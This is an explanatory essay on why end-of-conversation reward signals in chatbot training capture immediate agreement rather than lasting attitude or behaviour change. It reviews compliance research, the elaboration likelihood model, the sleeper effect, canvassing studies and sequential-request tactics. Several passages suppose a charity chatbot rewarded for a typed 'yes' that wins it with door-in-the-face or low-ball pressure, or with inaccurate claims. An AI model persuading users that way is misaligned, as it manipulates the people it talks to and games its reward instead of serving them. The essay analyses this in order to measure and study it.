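# Immediate agreement and lasting persuasion in the reward signals of conversational AI

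## What counts as compliance, lasting change and a reward signal

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT learn part of their behaviour from scores, which engineers call reward signals. A person, or a second model standing in for one, scores a reply or a whole conversation, and training then makes replies like the high-scoring ones more common. Scoring usually happens by the end of the conversation, so the score can only reflect what the user has said or felt up to that point. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that, for some kinds of influence, these immediate reactions are a poor guide to what the same person will think or do later.

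Suppose a charity's chatbot asks a woman for £10. She types "yes, I'll donate" and closes the window, but never pays. In a survey a month later, she gives the same opinion of the charity as she did before the chat.

Her "yes" is a stated agreement, recorded as a few words in a transcript. It is easy to record, but she could have said it for almost any reason, such as wanting to get back to work.

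Her attitude is how she evaluates the charity. In *Attitudes*, Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2021) use the conventional definition from the psychologists Eagly and Chaiken, a tendency to judge a particular thing with some degree of favour or disfavour. A belief is narrower: it is her estimate of how likely the charity is to have some attribute, such as spending most of its income on children, and she can often check it against facts. Albarracin and colleagues also allow an attitude to be either a stored memory or a judgement formed on the spot from whatever information is at hand. This complicates measurement, because someone who rates a charity a minute after reading about a hungry child may base her rating on that story, and a month later she will base it on something else.

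An intention is a plan to act. Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, treats intentions as signs of "how hard people are willing to try". Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, distinguish the vaguer intention to reach a goal (getting fit) from the more specific intention to perform a behaviour (exercising five times a week). Even the more specific kind predicts action only moderately. In the reviews that Conner and Norman cite, intentions explain 18 to 23% of the variation in what people do, and experiments that produce a medium-to-large change in intention produce a small-to-medium change in behaviour.

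Behaviour is the overt act, in this case the payment. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured it separately from opinion and stated willingness to act. After an AI had tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, the researchers asked them whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes counted as signers only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and pressed the button. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first study, the effect on support for the petition had practically no correlation with the effect on signing (r = 0.05), and the versions that changed opinion most did not win the most signatures.

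Later behaviour is a further thing again: a second gift next winter, say, or a monthly payment that is still running in the summer.

Compliance means saying or doing what someone asks without a matching change in what one believes or wants. The unpaid "yes" is an example, but a payment could also be one if she made it only to make the chatbot stop. Lasting change means a change in attitude or behaviour that the conversation caused and that a researcher can still measure at a stated later date. The definition includes a date because a change that lasts a week may be gone in a year.

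### Kelman's three processes

In his doctoral research, published in 1953, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman found a difference between what people said and what they thought. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) recounts how seventh-grade pupils received a message about comic books that contradicted their own opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. One group was strongly encouraged to support the message and promised an attractive reward for doing so, while another had much more freedom to choose. The first group conformed more in its essays, but questionnaires before and after showed that the second group changed its attitudes more. This was true even of the pupils in the second group whose essays opposed the message. Scoring the essays would therefore have ranked the two methods in the opposite order from scoring the questionnaires.

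Kelman soon found the division into public conformity and private acceptance too coarse. Religious conversion and "brainwashing" seemed to change what people believed, yet the new beliefs still depended on outside support. So Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, distinguished three processes by why a person accepts influence.

A person complies when she changes her behaviour to gain a reward or approval from the person or group influencing her, or to avoid a penalty. She shows the new behaviour only while they can observe it, directly or indirectly. This sense of the word is narrower than the general one because it specifies the motive.

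In identification, a person accepts influence to maintain a relationship that is part of how she sees herself. She may model herself on the other person or try to meet the expectations of her role in the relationship. The new behaviour doesn't depend on anyone watching, but it appears only when the relationship is on her mind.

In internalization, a person accepts influence because it fits her own values. The behaviour then appears whenever those values are relevant, although other considerations can outweigh them.

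Any of these could explain why she agreed to donate in the chat. If she said yes to avoid seeming mean, she no longer had that reason once she closed the window. If she had grown fond of the chatbot's persona, her commitment might last as long as she kept thinking about that persona. If she already cared about child poverty and the chatbot showed her that this charity was an effective way to reduce it, she would have had a reason to give that did not depend on the chatbot.

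To test the scheme, Kelman ran an experiment with Black first-year students at Morgan State College. Each student heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The topic stayed the same, but the speaker's source of power varied. One speaker came across as controlling things the students wanted, one as attractive, one as credible, and the fourth, for comparison, as low in all three respects. The students then filled in three questionnaires. For the first, the speaker was prominent in the students' minds and could see their answers. For the second, the speaker was prominent but could not see the answers. For the third, the speaker was not prominent and could not see the answers.

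The results matched the prediction. Students who had heard the powerful speaker expressed a changed opinion only when they were observed. Those who had heard the attractive speaker did so when the speaker was on their minds, whether or not they were observed. Those who had heard the credible speaker did so on all three questionnaires.

This is good evidence that different conditions can sustain the same apparent agreement. It is more indirect evidence about duration, because Kelman's conditions describe when people express an opinion, not how long they hold it. An opinion that someone voices under compliance could outlast an internalized one if the observation never stopped. With a chatbot, observation normally stops at the end of the session, and by then the usual reward signal has already been computed.

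### How a score changes a model

The standard method of training on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that can already produce fluent replies and runs in a loop.

First the model generates two or more replies to the same message, and human judges pick the one they prefer. Developers then use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a numerical score. In the formula that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the scores of replies A and B have to predict the judges' choices:

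P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. After that, the reward model can score millions of new replies without further human judgments.

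In the last step, the chatbot generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an update shifts the chatbot's probabilities. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the simplest version of the update rule, which is the same as in ordinary training on text except that it weights each generated response by its reward.

Suppose the person types that money is tight this month, and the model generates four different replies. Two conversations end in a "yes" and score 1, and two end in a "no" and score 0. The update raises the probability of the two replies that scored 1. Since the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one, the rest become less likely. Developers repeat this many times in small steps, because one large step on noisy scores can ruin the model.

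*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a family of methods that adjust the chatbot directly on the recorded preferences, without a reward model. These methods use the same kind of judgements as methods with a reward model, so the choice of method does not determine what the score measures.

The update doesn't depend on anything that happens after the scoring. If the donor's money doesn't arrive the next day, the chatbot's probabilities stay the same unless someone records the missing payment and turns it into a new score.

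### Where the score comes from

RLHF is named for human feedback, but the same update works with any numerical score that a developer can attach to a reply or a conversation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers feedback from both humans and AI models. The main sources of these scores differ in how soon they are available and in how they would have rated the donation chat.

| Source of the score | What it records | When it is available | Score for the donation chat |
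|---|---|---|---|
| Stated agreement | The "yes" in the transcript | At the last turn | High |
| Approval rating | The user's thumbs-up or stars | Seconds later, if the user gives one | High, if she enjoyed the chat |
| Judge model | Another model's assessment against written criteria | As soon as there is text | Depends on the criteria |
| Action | A payment or a completed signature | Minutes to days later | Zero |
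| Follow-up | Attitude or behaviour of the same person | Weeks or months later | Zero |

An end-of-conversation reward is one that a developer computes when the conversation ends, from the user's agreement, stated intention or rating. A reward model that has learned to predict approval ratings can score a reply even earlier, before any user has seen it.

Researchers have scored the same conversations in different ways. For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 text chats between pairs of paid online workers. One worker in each pair tried to persuade the other to donate part of their pay for the task to Save the Children. Afterwards, both workers privately entered an amount to donate. For 300 of the chats, annotators also marked whether the worker being persuaded had agreed to donate during the conversation.

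The data thus include both a promise and a donation decision, which do not always match. *Persuasive Dialogue Understanding* (2020) counts a dialogue as a success if the person agreed to donate. *Counterfactual Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome* (2024) uses the donation records, which divide the same 1,017 people into 545 donors and 472 non-donors. A system trained on agreement would learn what precedes a promise, while one trained on the donation records would learn what precedes a donation, though only one decided on within minutes of the chat.

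### The retention ratio

To find out how much of a change lasts, researchers need a control group and two measurements of the same people, one right after the conversation and one at a later follow-up. The retention ratio is the effect at the follow-up divided by the immediate effect, with both measured as differences from the control group.

Suppose a thousand people rate a charity from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. Half of them, chosen at random, talk to the charity's chatbot, while the other half, the control group, talk to a chatbot about recycling. Right afterwards the first group averages 62 and the control group 52, so the effect is 10 points. A month later the averages are 57 and 54, so the effect is 3 points. The retention ratio is 3 divided by 10, or 30%.

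The first group rose by 12 points and was still 7 points up after a month. But the control group also rose by 4 points over the month, perhaps because of a television appeal, and that rise can't be attributed to the chatbot. Without the control group, the data would suggest that 58% of the change survived, which overstates the chatbot's lasting effect.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured attitudes to British policy questions right after a conversation with an AI and again five to ten months later. Among people who answered both times, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers put the share retained at 14%. The 95% confidence interval for the later effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so even if the first figure is treated as exact, the share retained could be anywhere from about 3% to 25%.

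Interpreting the ratio requires knowing the size of the initial effect. A conversation that moves opinion by 2 points and retains half of that leaves a lasting change of 1 point, which is less than the AI in this experiment achieved by retaining 14%. When the initial effect is close to zero, the ratio is too unstable to be of much use.

A high ratio also does not show that the change was beneficial, since false beliefs can last. In the same experiments, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants seemed largely unable to tell them apart. A brief change can also be useful. If a chatbot persuades someone to get an overdue vaccination, she benefits even if her opinion of vaccines is back where it started by the following month. Whether developers should reward lasting change is therefore a separate question from how to measure it.

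## Why some changes of mind last and others fade

Two people can leave a conversation with the same opinion but hold it for very different lengths of time. Suppose two men rate a charity at 70 out of 100 after talking to its chatbot. One enjoyed the chatbot's friendly manner. The other worked out what £10 would buy and compared it with the charity he already supports. An end-of-conversation reward gives both conversations the same score, but most psychologists would expect the second man to have the stronger attitude, meaning one that lasts, withstands counter-arguments and guides what he does. Strength is separate from extremity, since someone can rate a charity at 95 on a whim and forget about it within days.

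### The elaboration likelihood model

The best-known explanation of the difference is the elaboration likelihood model, which began as an attempt to explain why some persuasion experiments produced lasting changes and others didn't. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines elaboration as careful thinking about information relevant to an issue. A person elaborates on an argument when she compares it with what she already knows, works out what it implies and judges its merits. Repeating the argument to herself doesn't count, because she adds nothing of her own.

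In this model, people want to hold correct attitudes but lack the time to examine every message. How much a person thinks about a message depends on her motivation and her ability. Motivation is higher when the issue affects her personally, when she is responsible for the decision, or when she generally enjoys thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Ability depends on how much she knows about the subject, how clear the message is, and whether anything is distracting her. She needs both to examine a message carefully, so a donor who cares about child poverty but is reading on a crowded bus may have to decide on simpler grounds.

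When a person is highly motivated and able to think about a message, persuasion takes what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. She weighs the arguments and forms her own thoughts about them. Her attitude moves towards the message if those thoughts are mostly favourable and she stores them in memory, and away from it if they are mostly unfavourable. A weak argument can therefore do worst with an attentive audience.

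When a person's motivation or ability to evaluate arguments is low, any change of mind takes the peripheral route. The person relies on a cue, such as an attractive or expert speaker, a pleasant mood or the number of arguments, and does not examine the arguments. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most real conversations fall somewhere between them.

What counts as a cue depends on the person. Petty and Cacioppo describe a study by Snyder and DeBono that showed people advertisements for products such as a mint-flavoured coffee. Some advertisements promised a cosy evening and others described the flavours. People who cared a lot about the impression they make on others were willing to pay more for products advertised the first way, and people who cared less were willing to pay more for those advertised the second way. Petty and Cacioppo say both groups followed the central route,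 since for the first group the image was a real merit of the product.

The central route does not guarantee accuracy either. Someone with a stake in the answer, such as a parent deciding whether their child is a delinquent, may think hard but consider mainly one side.

Petty and Cacioppo give several reasons why thought-through attitudes should be stronger. To evaluate each argument, a person has to recall what she already knows about the subject, and each time she does so she strengthens the links between her new judgement and the rest of her knowledge. A month later, the judgement and the reasons for it come to mind more easily. If someone then attacks the charity, she can use those reasons to answer. If she reaches a payment page, she is more likely to remember her attitude in time to act on it. She may also remember having thought the matter over, which makes her more confident. Someone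 who relied on a cue may have connected it with the charity only once.

This prediction compares people whose attitudes changed by the same amount in response to the same message. It has exceptions. Petty and Cacioppo accept that a cue can produce a durable attitude if people meet it often enough, which is one reason advertisers repeat their ads. A peripheral change can also turn into a central one. A man who donates to a charity on impulse has a new reason to read about it, and may find better grounds for the attitude he already holds.

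### Testing the two routes

In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983), Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann tested the first half of the model with an advertisement for a disposable razor. They varied the strength of the arguments, whether the endorsers were famous athletes or ordinary citizens, and how much the advertisement mattered to participants, some of whom expected to choose a razor as a gift at the end. The strength of the arguments made more difference to participants who expected the gift, while the fame of the endorsers made more difference to the others. The experiment shows that involvement changes what persuades people, but it did not test how long the effects lasted.

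Chaiken's (1980) *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* examined what changes people's opinions and whether the changes persist. Students read a message with either two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable communicator. Some expected to discuss the topic at a later session, and others expected to discuss something else. The first group's opinions changed more with six arguments than with two. The communicator's likeability made no difference to that group, but it did affect the second group's opinions. Opinions based on the message's content were also more persistent than those based on its source.

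In *Personality and Persuasion*, Haugtvedt and Petty (1992) showed a television advertisement for a telephone answering machine to students with a high or low need for cognition. The two groups liked the product about equally right afterwards, but two days later the students with a high need for cognition had kept more of their new attitude. In a second experiment, a message about the safety of a food additive persuaded both groups to a similar degree, but the students with a high need for cognition held on to their new view better when they met an opposing message.

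The delay was only two days, though, and researchers can't randomly assign a personality trait. Students who enjoy thinking may also have better memories or know more about consumer products, which could explain the result. *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, a field experiment, also found that need for cognition was related to how long attitudes persisted, but other differences between people could explain that result too.

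The main theoretical criticism is that the two routes are one. Kruglanski and Thompson argued in *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999) that people use cues and arguments in the same way, as evidence for a conclusion. "An expert recommends this charity, and experts are usually right" has the same logical form as "this charity spends most of its money on children, and good charities do that". Earlier experiments had usually described the source in a line or two and then presented the arguments at length, so any difference between the effects of cues and arguments could have come from the length and difficulty of the information. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the source information long and demanding, it had more influence on people who were motivated to think, as arguments do.

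Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model can reply that it never tied the routes to particular kinds of content, as the coffee advertisements show. But if the same smile can act as a cue for one person and a reason for another, and can prompt a third to think harder, the model can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. Both sides can accept that attitudes last longer when people think more. An experiment on persistence should therefore vary how much people think, since a transcript can contain arguments that nobody considered.

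### The sleeper effect

Influence usually declines with time, but under some conditions it grows. During the Second World War, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield tested an army propaganda film on American soldiers. They measured opinions either five days or nine weeks after the showing. The difference between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger at nine weeks. They called this delayed increase the sleeper effect.

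Their first explanation was that the soldiers had distrusted the source of the film and later forgot it while remembering the content. Later experiments by Hovland and others undermined this account, because people could still name the untrustworthy source when asked. Hovland and Weiss then proposed that the source and the message become separated in memory, so that people thinking about the issue recall the arguments without the reason for doubting them. In 1988 Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues offered a third explanation, that the message and the reason to doubt it both lose influence but at different speeds. Across 17 experiments, they found a sleeper effect mostly when the reason for doubt came after the message, and generally not when it came first.

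*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. For each data set, researchers gave people a persuasive message and a reason to discount it, and measured persuasion at least twice. The first delayed measurement came an average of 18 days after the message. The changes between the two measurements, in standard deviations, were as follows.

| What people received | Change in agreement over time |
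|---|---|
| A message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 |
| A message with no information about trust | −0.11 |
| A message with a reason to distrust it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

On average, agreement with distrusted messages rose slightly, but no more than it did among people who had received no message. The more dependable finding is that the gap between trusted and distrusted messages narrowed, because trusted messages lost influence while distrusted ones kept theirs. A score taken immediately would therefore exaggerate the benefit of having a trusted speaker.

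Agreement grew relative to the control group only when the reason for doubt followed the message and people were able and motivated to think about the content, for example because they heard it more than once or because it affected them. Under those conditions, agreement rose by about 0.25 standard deviations. It rose most where the reason for doubt had initially cancelled nearly all of the message's effect. In the 11 data sets with the relevant figures, the increase was smaller where more people remembered the reason for doubt.

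Two of the experiments that Kumkale and Albarracín describe link this growth to elaboration. Mazursky and Schul gave people a message about a new type of car and later a disclaimer. They asked some participants to imagine driving the car and to write down their thoughts about the arguments. Agreement rose over time by 0.59 standard deviations in this group and fell by 0.26 among participants who weren't given these instructions. Priester, Petty and colleagues placed the reason for doubt after the message and compared people by need for cognition. Agreement rose by 0.61 among those who scored high and fell by 0.17 among those who scored low, but the 95% confidence intervals for both estimates include zero.

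This imprecision is typical. The median study in the meta-analysis had 27 people in the group given a reason for doubt, too few to detect an effect of 0.20 reliably. In addition, 88% of the samples were university students. Disclaimers produced larger increases than untrustworthy sources did, but researchers always placed the disclaimers after the message, so the effects of the type of warning and its timing are hard to separate.

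The timing of doubt matters for chatbots. Someone who distrusts AI usually knows from the start that she is talking to one, and the experiments give little reason to expect her agreement to grow later. A correction at the end of a chat is closer to the conditions that produce a sleeper effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) similarly found that warnings on fake news helped briefly before readers' partisan bias returned. If a chatbot makes a persuasive false claim and then withdraws it, an immediate test could show no effect even though some of the belief later returns.

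### Advertisements that fade

Political campaigns have provided larger tests outside the laboratory. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues worked with the re-election campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry, which let them randomly choose when its television advertising began in different media markets and how much of it ran. Interviewers telephoned about 1,000 registered voters a day. A week of heavy advertising raised support for Perry by roughly five percentage points, but within a week or two little of the effect remained.

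Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, found a similar pattern in data from the 2000 presidential election and from state and congressional elections in 2006. Most of the effect of advertising disappeared quickly, although part lasted at least six weeks in the presidential race. In the 2006 races the immediate effects were larger but faded faster and more completely. A campaign that judged its advertisements by their immediate effect would therefore have given higher ratings to the ones with less lasting influence.

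The researchers explained the mixed results by distinguishing attitudes formed on the spot from stored ones. An advertisement affects an opinion formed on the spot only while the advertisement is fresh in memory, but a voter who updates a stored evaluation while watching can keep the new one after forgetting what changed it. Neither study observed these processes directly. Campaigns also usually include plenty of rival advertising, which can wear away an effect.

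### Deep canvassing

Persuasion does not last just because it happens in person rather than through television. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, estimated from 49 field experiments that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Early contact often seemed to persuade voters in surveys taken immediately afterwards, but the effect had almost always disappeared by election day.

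Activists at the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed deep canvassing, a longer and more personal kind of conversation, after California voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008. The first prominent evidence that the method worked was false. A 2014 paper in *Science* reported that short conversations with gay canvassers had changed opinions for months. The journal retracted it after Broockman, Kalla and a colleague tried to build on the study and found serious irregularities in the data.

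Broockman and Kalla (2016) then published a real test, *Durably reducing transphobia*. In Miami, 56 canvassers visited voters to talk about transgender people and a local law that protected them from discrimination. Of the 501 voters who took part, a randomly chosen group had this conversation and the rest talked about recycling. The two groups were comparable because everyone in both had agreed to answer surveys and had come to the door.

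The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and the voters did much of the talking and most of the reasoning. Canvassers asked voters for their opinion of the law, showed them a video with arguments on both sides and asked them to explain their views. The canvassers then invited voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether that experience helped them understand what transgender people go through. At the end, they asked whether the conversation had changed the voters' minds, and why.

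The researchers surveyed voters three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months after the visit, using surveys that appeared unconnected with it. Feelings towards transgender people improved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale relative to the recycling group, and the improvement remained at three months. Support for the law was also higher, even after the researchers had shown voters opposing arguments. Both transgender and non-transgender canvassers achieved lasting change, so meeting a member of the group in person can't fully explain the effect.

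The elaboration likelihood model fits these results quite well, since the canvassers made the subject personal and asked voters to think. But they did several things at once, so the experiment could not show which mattered. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2020) reported three further experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. The first concerned unauthorised immigrants and compared two versions of the conversation with a control. In one, canvassers only made arguments. In the other, they made the same arguments but also exchanged personal stories with the voter and listened without judging.

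The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The version with stories reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. In the other two experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, the effects were 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations. The conversations thus worked only with the non-judgmental exchange of stories, at least on these subjects and with these arguments.

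This finding limits what one can infer from the model. Voters in the arguments-only group heard reasons in a live conversation, but the reasons did not change their views. Perhaps they spent the time thinking of objections, which the model allows, or perhaps voters cared more about the information in the stories, which this group did not hear. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) later provided evidence that hearing about another person's experiences was the effective part of the exchange. If that is right, getting voters to reason from their own lives mattered less than the first experiment suggested.

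The contrast with advertising is also complicated by other differences between the studies. Canvassers talked about groups of people, while the advertisements promoted candidates during a contest. The canvassing experiments also measured people who had had a conversation, while the Texas polls included many voters who never saw the advertisements. The canvassing experiments do establish that a single short conversation can cause a change that is still measurable months later. Finding out whether conversations with an AI do the same requires following up with the people who had them.

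### Predictions for a chatbot

A developer could test the predictions that follow from these findings by randomly assigning users to different versions of a chatbot, but the differences are likely to be small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021), which re-analysed existing meta-analyses, found that changes in how a message is written usually matter little and that their effects vary widely from case to case. A simple comparison needs about 2,450 people in each group to answer the follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.08 standard deviations.

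Asking users to reason should slow the decay of attitude change. To test this, one version of the chatbot could ask users to explain how each argument applies to their own situation, while another presents the same arguments without asking for a response. If both versions change attitudes by the same amount at first, the version that asks for reasoning should have a higher retention ratio a month later. Researchers would also need to check that the questions made people think more. *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?* (Lindenberger, 2025) distinguishes objective measures of how much people elaborated from their own impressions of it, and the two may disagree.

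Researchers could test whether a persona's effect fades faster than an argument's by combining a warm or neutral persona with strong or weak arguments. Among users with little at stake, the warm persona should raise agreement at the end of the chat, but much of that advantage should be gone by the follow-up. Strong arguments should keep more of their advantage, especially among users whom the decision affects. If the persona's effect lasts just as long, then either the peripheral route is more durable than the elaboration likelihood model predicts or users have treated warmth itself as a reason to agree.

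On subjects that involve prejudice, changes of mind should last longer when arguments come with a story. A chatbot has no life of its own, so it would have to relay a real person's experience, and the canvassing results may not carry over. Researchers could test this by giving two versions of a chatbot the same arguments, adding a story to one of them and comparing users' attitudes after four months.

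Attitudes that people have thought through should also hold up better against opposition. If researchers show every user the same counter-argument two weeks after the chat, those who reasoned for themselves should keep more of their new opinion and be more likely to act on it when given a chance to donate or sign something.

Reminders should help too, particularly when the first conversation gave users little to remember. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), people read a warning about misleading tactics, and some read it again 10 days later. The study tested their resistance to a misleading petition about climate science up to 30 days after the first reading. Boosters aimed at memory made resistance last longer. A chatbot could send half its users a short summary of their own reasons 10 days after the chat. If changes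 of mind fade because people forget, those users should keep more of the change at 30 days than the others.

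## Tactics that win a yes but not always the act

Some persuaders make two requests in a planned order, so that the first makes the second harder to refuse. This can win a yes without giving the other person any new reason to want what is offered. A chatbot can follow such a script as easily as a doorstep fundraiser, and if it is rewarded for agreement at the end of the conversation, it gets the full reward for that yes. Psychologists have tested these tactics since the 1960s. Many experiments recorded only whether people agreed, but some also checked whether they paid or turned up.

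### How sequential requests work

A persuader who uses the door-in-the-face technique starts with a request so large that almost everyone refuses it, then asks for what she wanted. The charity's chatbot might ask for £100 a month and, after the refusal, for a single gift of £10. Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced the technique in 1975. According to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, the researchers first asked some people in their experiment for two years of community service. Those who refused then agreed to a single afternoon of volunteering more often than people who heard only the smaller request.

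Cialdini's group explained this by reciprocal concessions. Most people feel they should give way to someone who has given way to them. A persuader who asks for less seems to have given way, and the other person can return the favour only by agreeing. In support of this account, the technique failed when a different person made the second request, or when people heard both requests at once and could choose between them.

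In *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance* (1976), Miller, Seligman and colleagues proposed that £10 simply looks cheap after £100. Their callers telephoned 77 students about volunteering at a mental health agency. They asked one group to volunteer for two hours a week for two years and, after the students refused, asked them to do a single two-hour session. They asked a control group only about the single session.

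Callers described two different single-session jobs, one after the other, to each of two more groups of students. They told one group that the second job was easier for the student, which made the request less demanding without any concession by the caller. They told the other group that the second job was less useful to the caller, which was a concession that didn't make the request less demanding. Students who agreed then made an appointment with the programme's director.

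| What the caller offered | Agreed by telephone | Kept the appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, then a single session | 76.5% | 64.7% |
| A second job that was easier for the student | 78.9% | 57.9% |
| A second job that was less useful to the caller | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| A single session only | 28.6% | 14.3% |

Lowering the cost accounted for nearly all of the effect, which favours contrast over reciprocity. But each group had only about 20 students, and later evidence favours reciprocity. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated Cialdini's experiment on another continent in *Does social psychology persist over half a century* (2021), and people agreed about as often as in the original 45 years earlier. The researchers reported that further analyses supported reciprocity in *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

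Under either explanation, the woman in the chat has learned nothing that would make her care more about the charity. The pressure she feels may also be brief. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis, found that door-in-the-face worked only when the second request came soon after the first.

The foot-in-the-door technique reverses the order by starting with a small request. The persuader might ask the woman to endorse a statement about child poverty, then ask for money once she has agreed. In the classic 1966 experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to endorse a petition or put up a small sign, and those who agreed were later more willing to have a larger sign in their yard. The usual explanation is self-perception, meaning that a person who has helped once starts to see herself as someone who helps.

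Self-perception theory doesn't fully explain the foot-in-the-door technique. The 1984 meta-analysis found an average correlation of only 0.17 between using the technique and getting agreement, even under the best conditions. The theory also predicts that a more demanding first request will work better, but the meta-analysis found no such pattern. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argued that several processes operate at once, including a wish to be consistent, a sense of commitment and reactance. Whether the technique succeeds depends on how they combine.

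In the low-ball technique, the persuader gets agreement at one price and then raises it. A car seller might shake hands on a deal and then pretend to discover that the car costs $500 more. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) pooled 19 comparisons covering 1,749 participants. Of the people who had first agreed to a lower price, 53.7% accepted the higher one, compared with 32.6% of those who heard only the higher price.

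Burger and Caputo give three possible reasons: the buyer may feel committed to the purchase, feel committed to the seller she has promised to help, or worry that backing out will make her look insincere. The effect shrinks or disappears when a different person names the higher price, which suggests that the promise to a particular person matters.

The 53.7% may be too high, because Burger and Caputo included only published studies and added up the raw numbers across them. Groups of unequal size can distort such a total. One experiment, for example, contributed 64 people to the low-ball group and only 24 to the control group. The technique also has limits. Wang, Brownstein and Katzev asked people for a total of $2 for a cancer charity. When they started at $1.50, 40.5% gave the full amount, but when they started at 50 cents, only 10.8% did, compared with 26.3% after a plain request for $2.

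Isenberg and Brauer (2014), in *Commitment and Consistency*, describe commitments as acts that bind people to later behaviour, and people who commit themselves are more likely to follow through. A "yes" that these methods produce in a transcript might therefore help cause the donation it promises, but only a count of donations can show how often it does.

### Door-in-the-face and what people did next

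The largest body of evidence on agreement and action concerns the door-in-the-face technique. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (Feeley, Anker and Aloe, 2012) combined the first 35 years of experiments and separated verbal compliance (saying yes) from behavioural compliance (doing what was asked). The technique's correlation with verbal compliance was 0.126 across 78 comparisons. Its correlation with behavioural compliance was 0.052 across 39 comparisons, too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

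If an experiment has two groups of equal size and half of all participants comply, a correlation of 0.126 means that about 56% of the door-in-the-face group comply, compared with 44% of the control group. A correlation of 0.052 means that about 53% and 47% comply, respectively.

The University at Buffalo's press release *Famous 'Door-In-The-Face' Persuasion Strategy Results in Verbal, But Not Behavioral Compliance* (2012) concluded that the technique may get people to agree to a donation but does not get them to follow through. (It also gave the figure for agreement, 0.126, as the figure for behaviour.) That conclusion was too strong even at the time, because a non-significant average doesn't rule out a small effect. At least half of the 78 comparisons of agreement also had no matching measure of behaviour, so the two averages come partly from different experiments with different requests.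 The gap between them doesn't measure how often people who agreed failed to follow through.

*50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) added more recent experiments.

| Review | Verbal compliance | Behavioural compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | r = 0.126 (78 comparisons) | r = 0.052 (39 comparisons), not significant |
| 2025 | r = 0.14 (89 comparisons) | r = 0.08 (53 comparisons), significant |

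The update finds that door-in-the-face changes, on average, what people do as well as what they say. But the effect on behaviour is still only a little over half the effect on agreement, and it may be smaller in practice than the correlation suggests. If one person in ten performs the act, a correlation of 0.08 amounts to about five extra acts per hundred people.

Effects on behaviour grew over the years, while effects on agreement did not. The newer experiments may have used better versions of the technique or easier requests, but an average can't show which.

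The technique's effect also depends on the kind of request, and the two reviews found different patterns. In the 2012 review, it gained more agreement when people were asked for their time, as volunteers or research participants, than when they were asked for things such as money. In the 2025 review, its effect on behaviour was larger for money than for volunteering. One plausible reason is that a donor can often pay on the spot, while a volunteer has to turn up on another day. A developer who measured only agreement might therefore conclude that the technique suits recruiting volunteers, even though it may increase attendance less than it increases donations.

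Individual experiments can differ greatly from these averages. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, 11 of the 13 students who agreed after refusing the two-year commitment kept their appointments, compared with three of the six who agreed to the plain request. The technique produced more promises, and students kept a larger share of them, though with numbers this small the difference in share could easily be chance. The result still shows that agreement won by a tactic can lead to action.

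### Promises that people did not keep

Whether people follow through often depends more on the act requested than on the tactic. In *Blood Donation and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, Foss and Dempsey (1979) tried to recruit blood donors in university dormitories. In their first experiment, Red Cross volunteers asked some students to put a poster on their door and then, either immediately or up to five days later, to give blood. Of these students, 54% agreed to donate, compared with 53% of those asked only to give blood. In both groups, 26% turned up.

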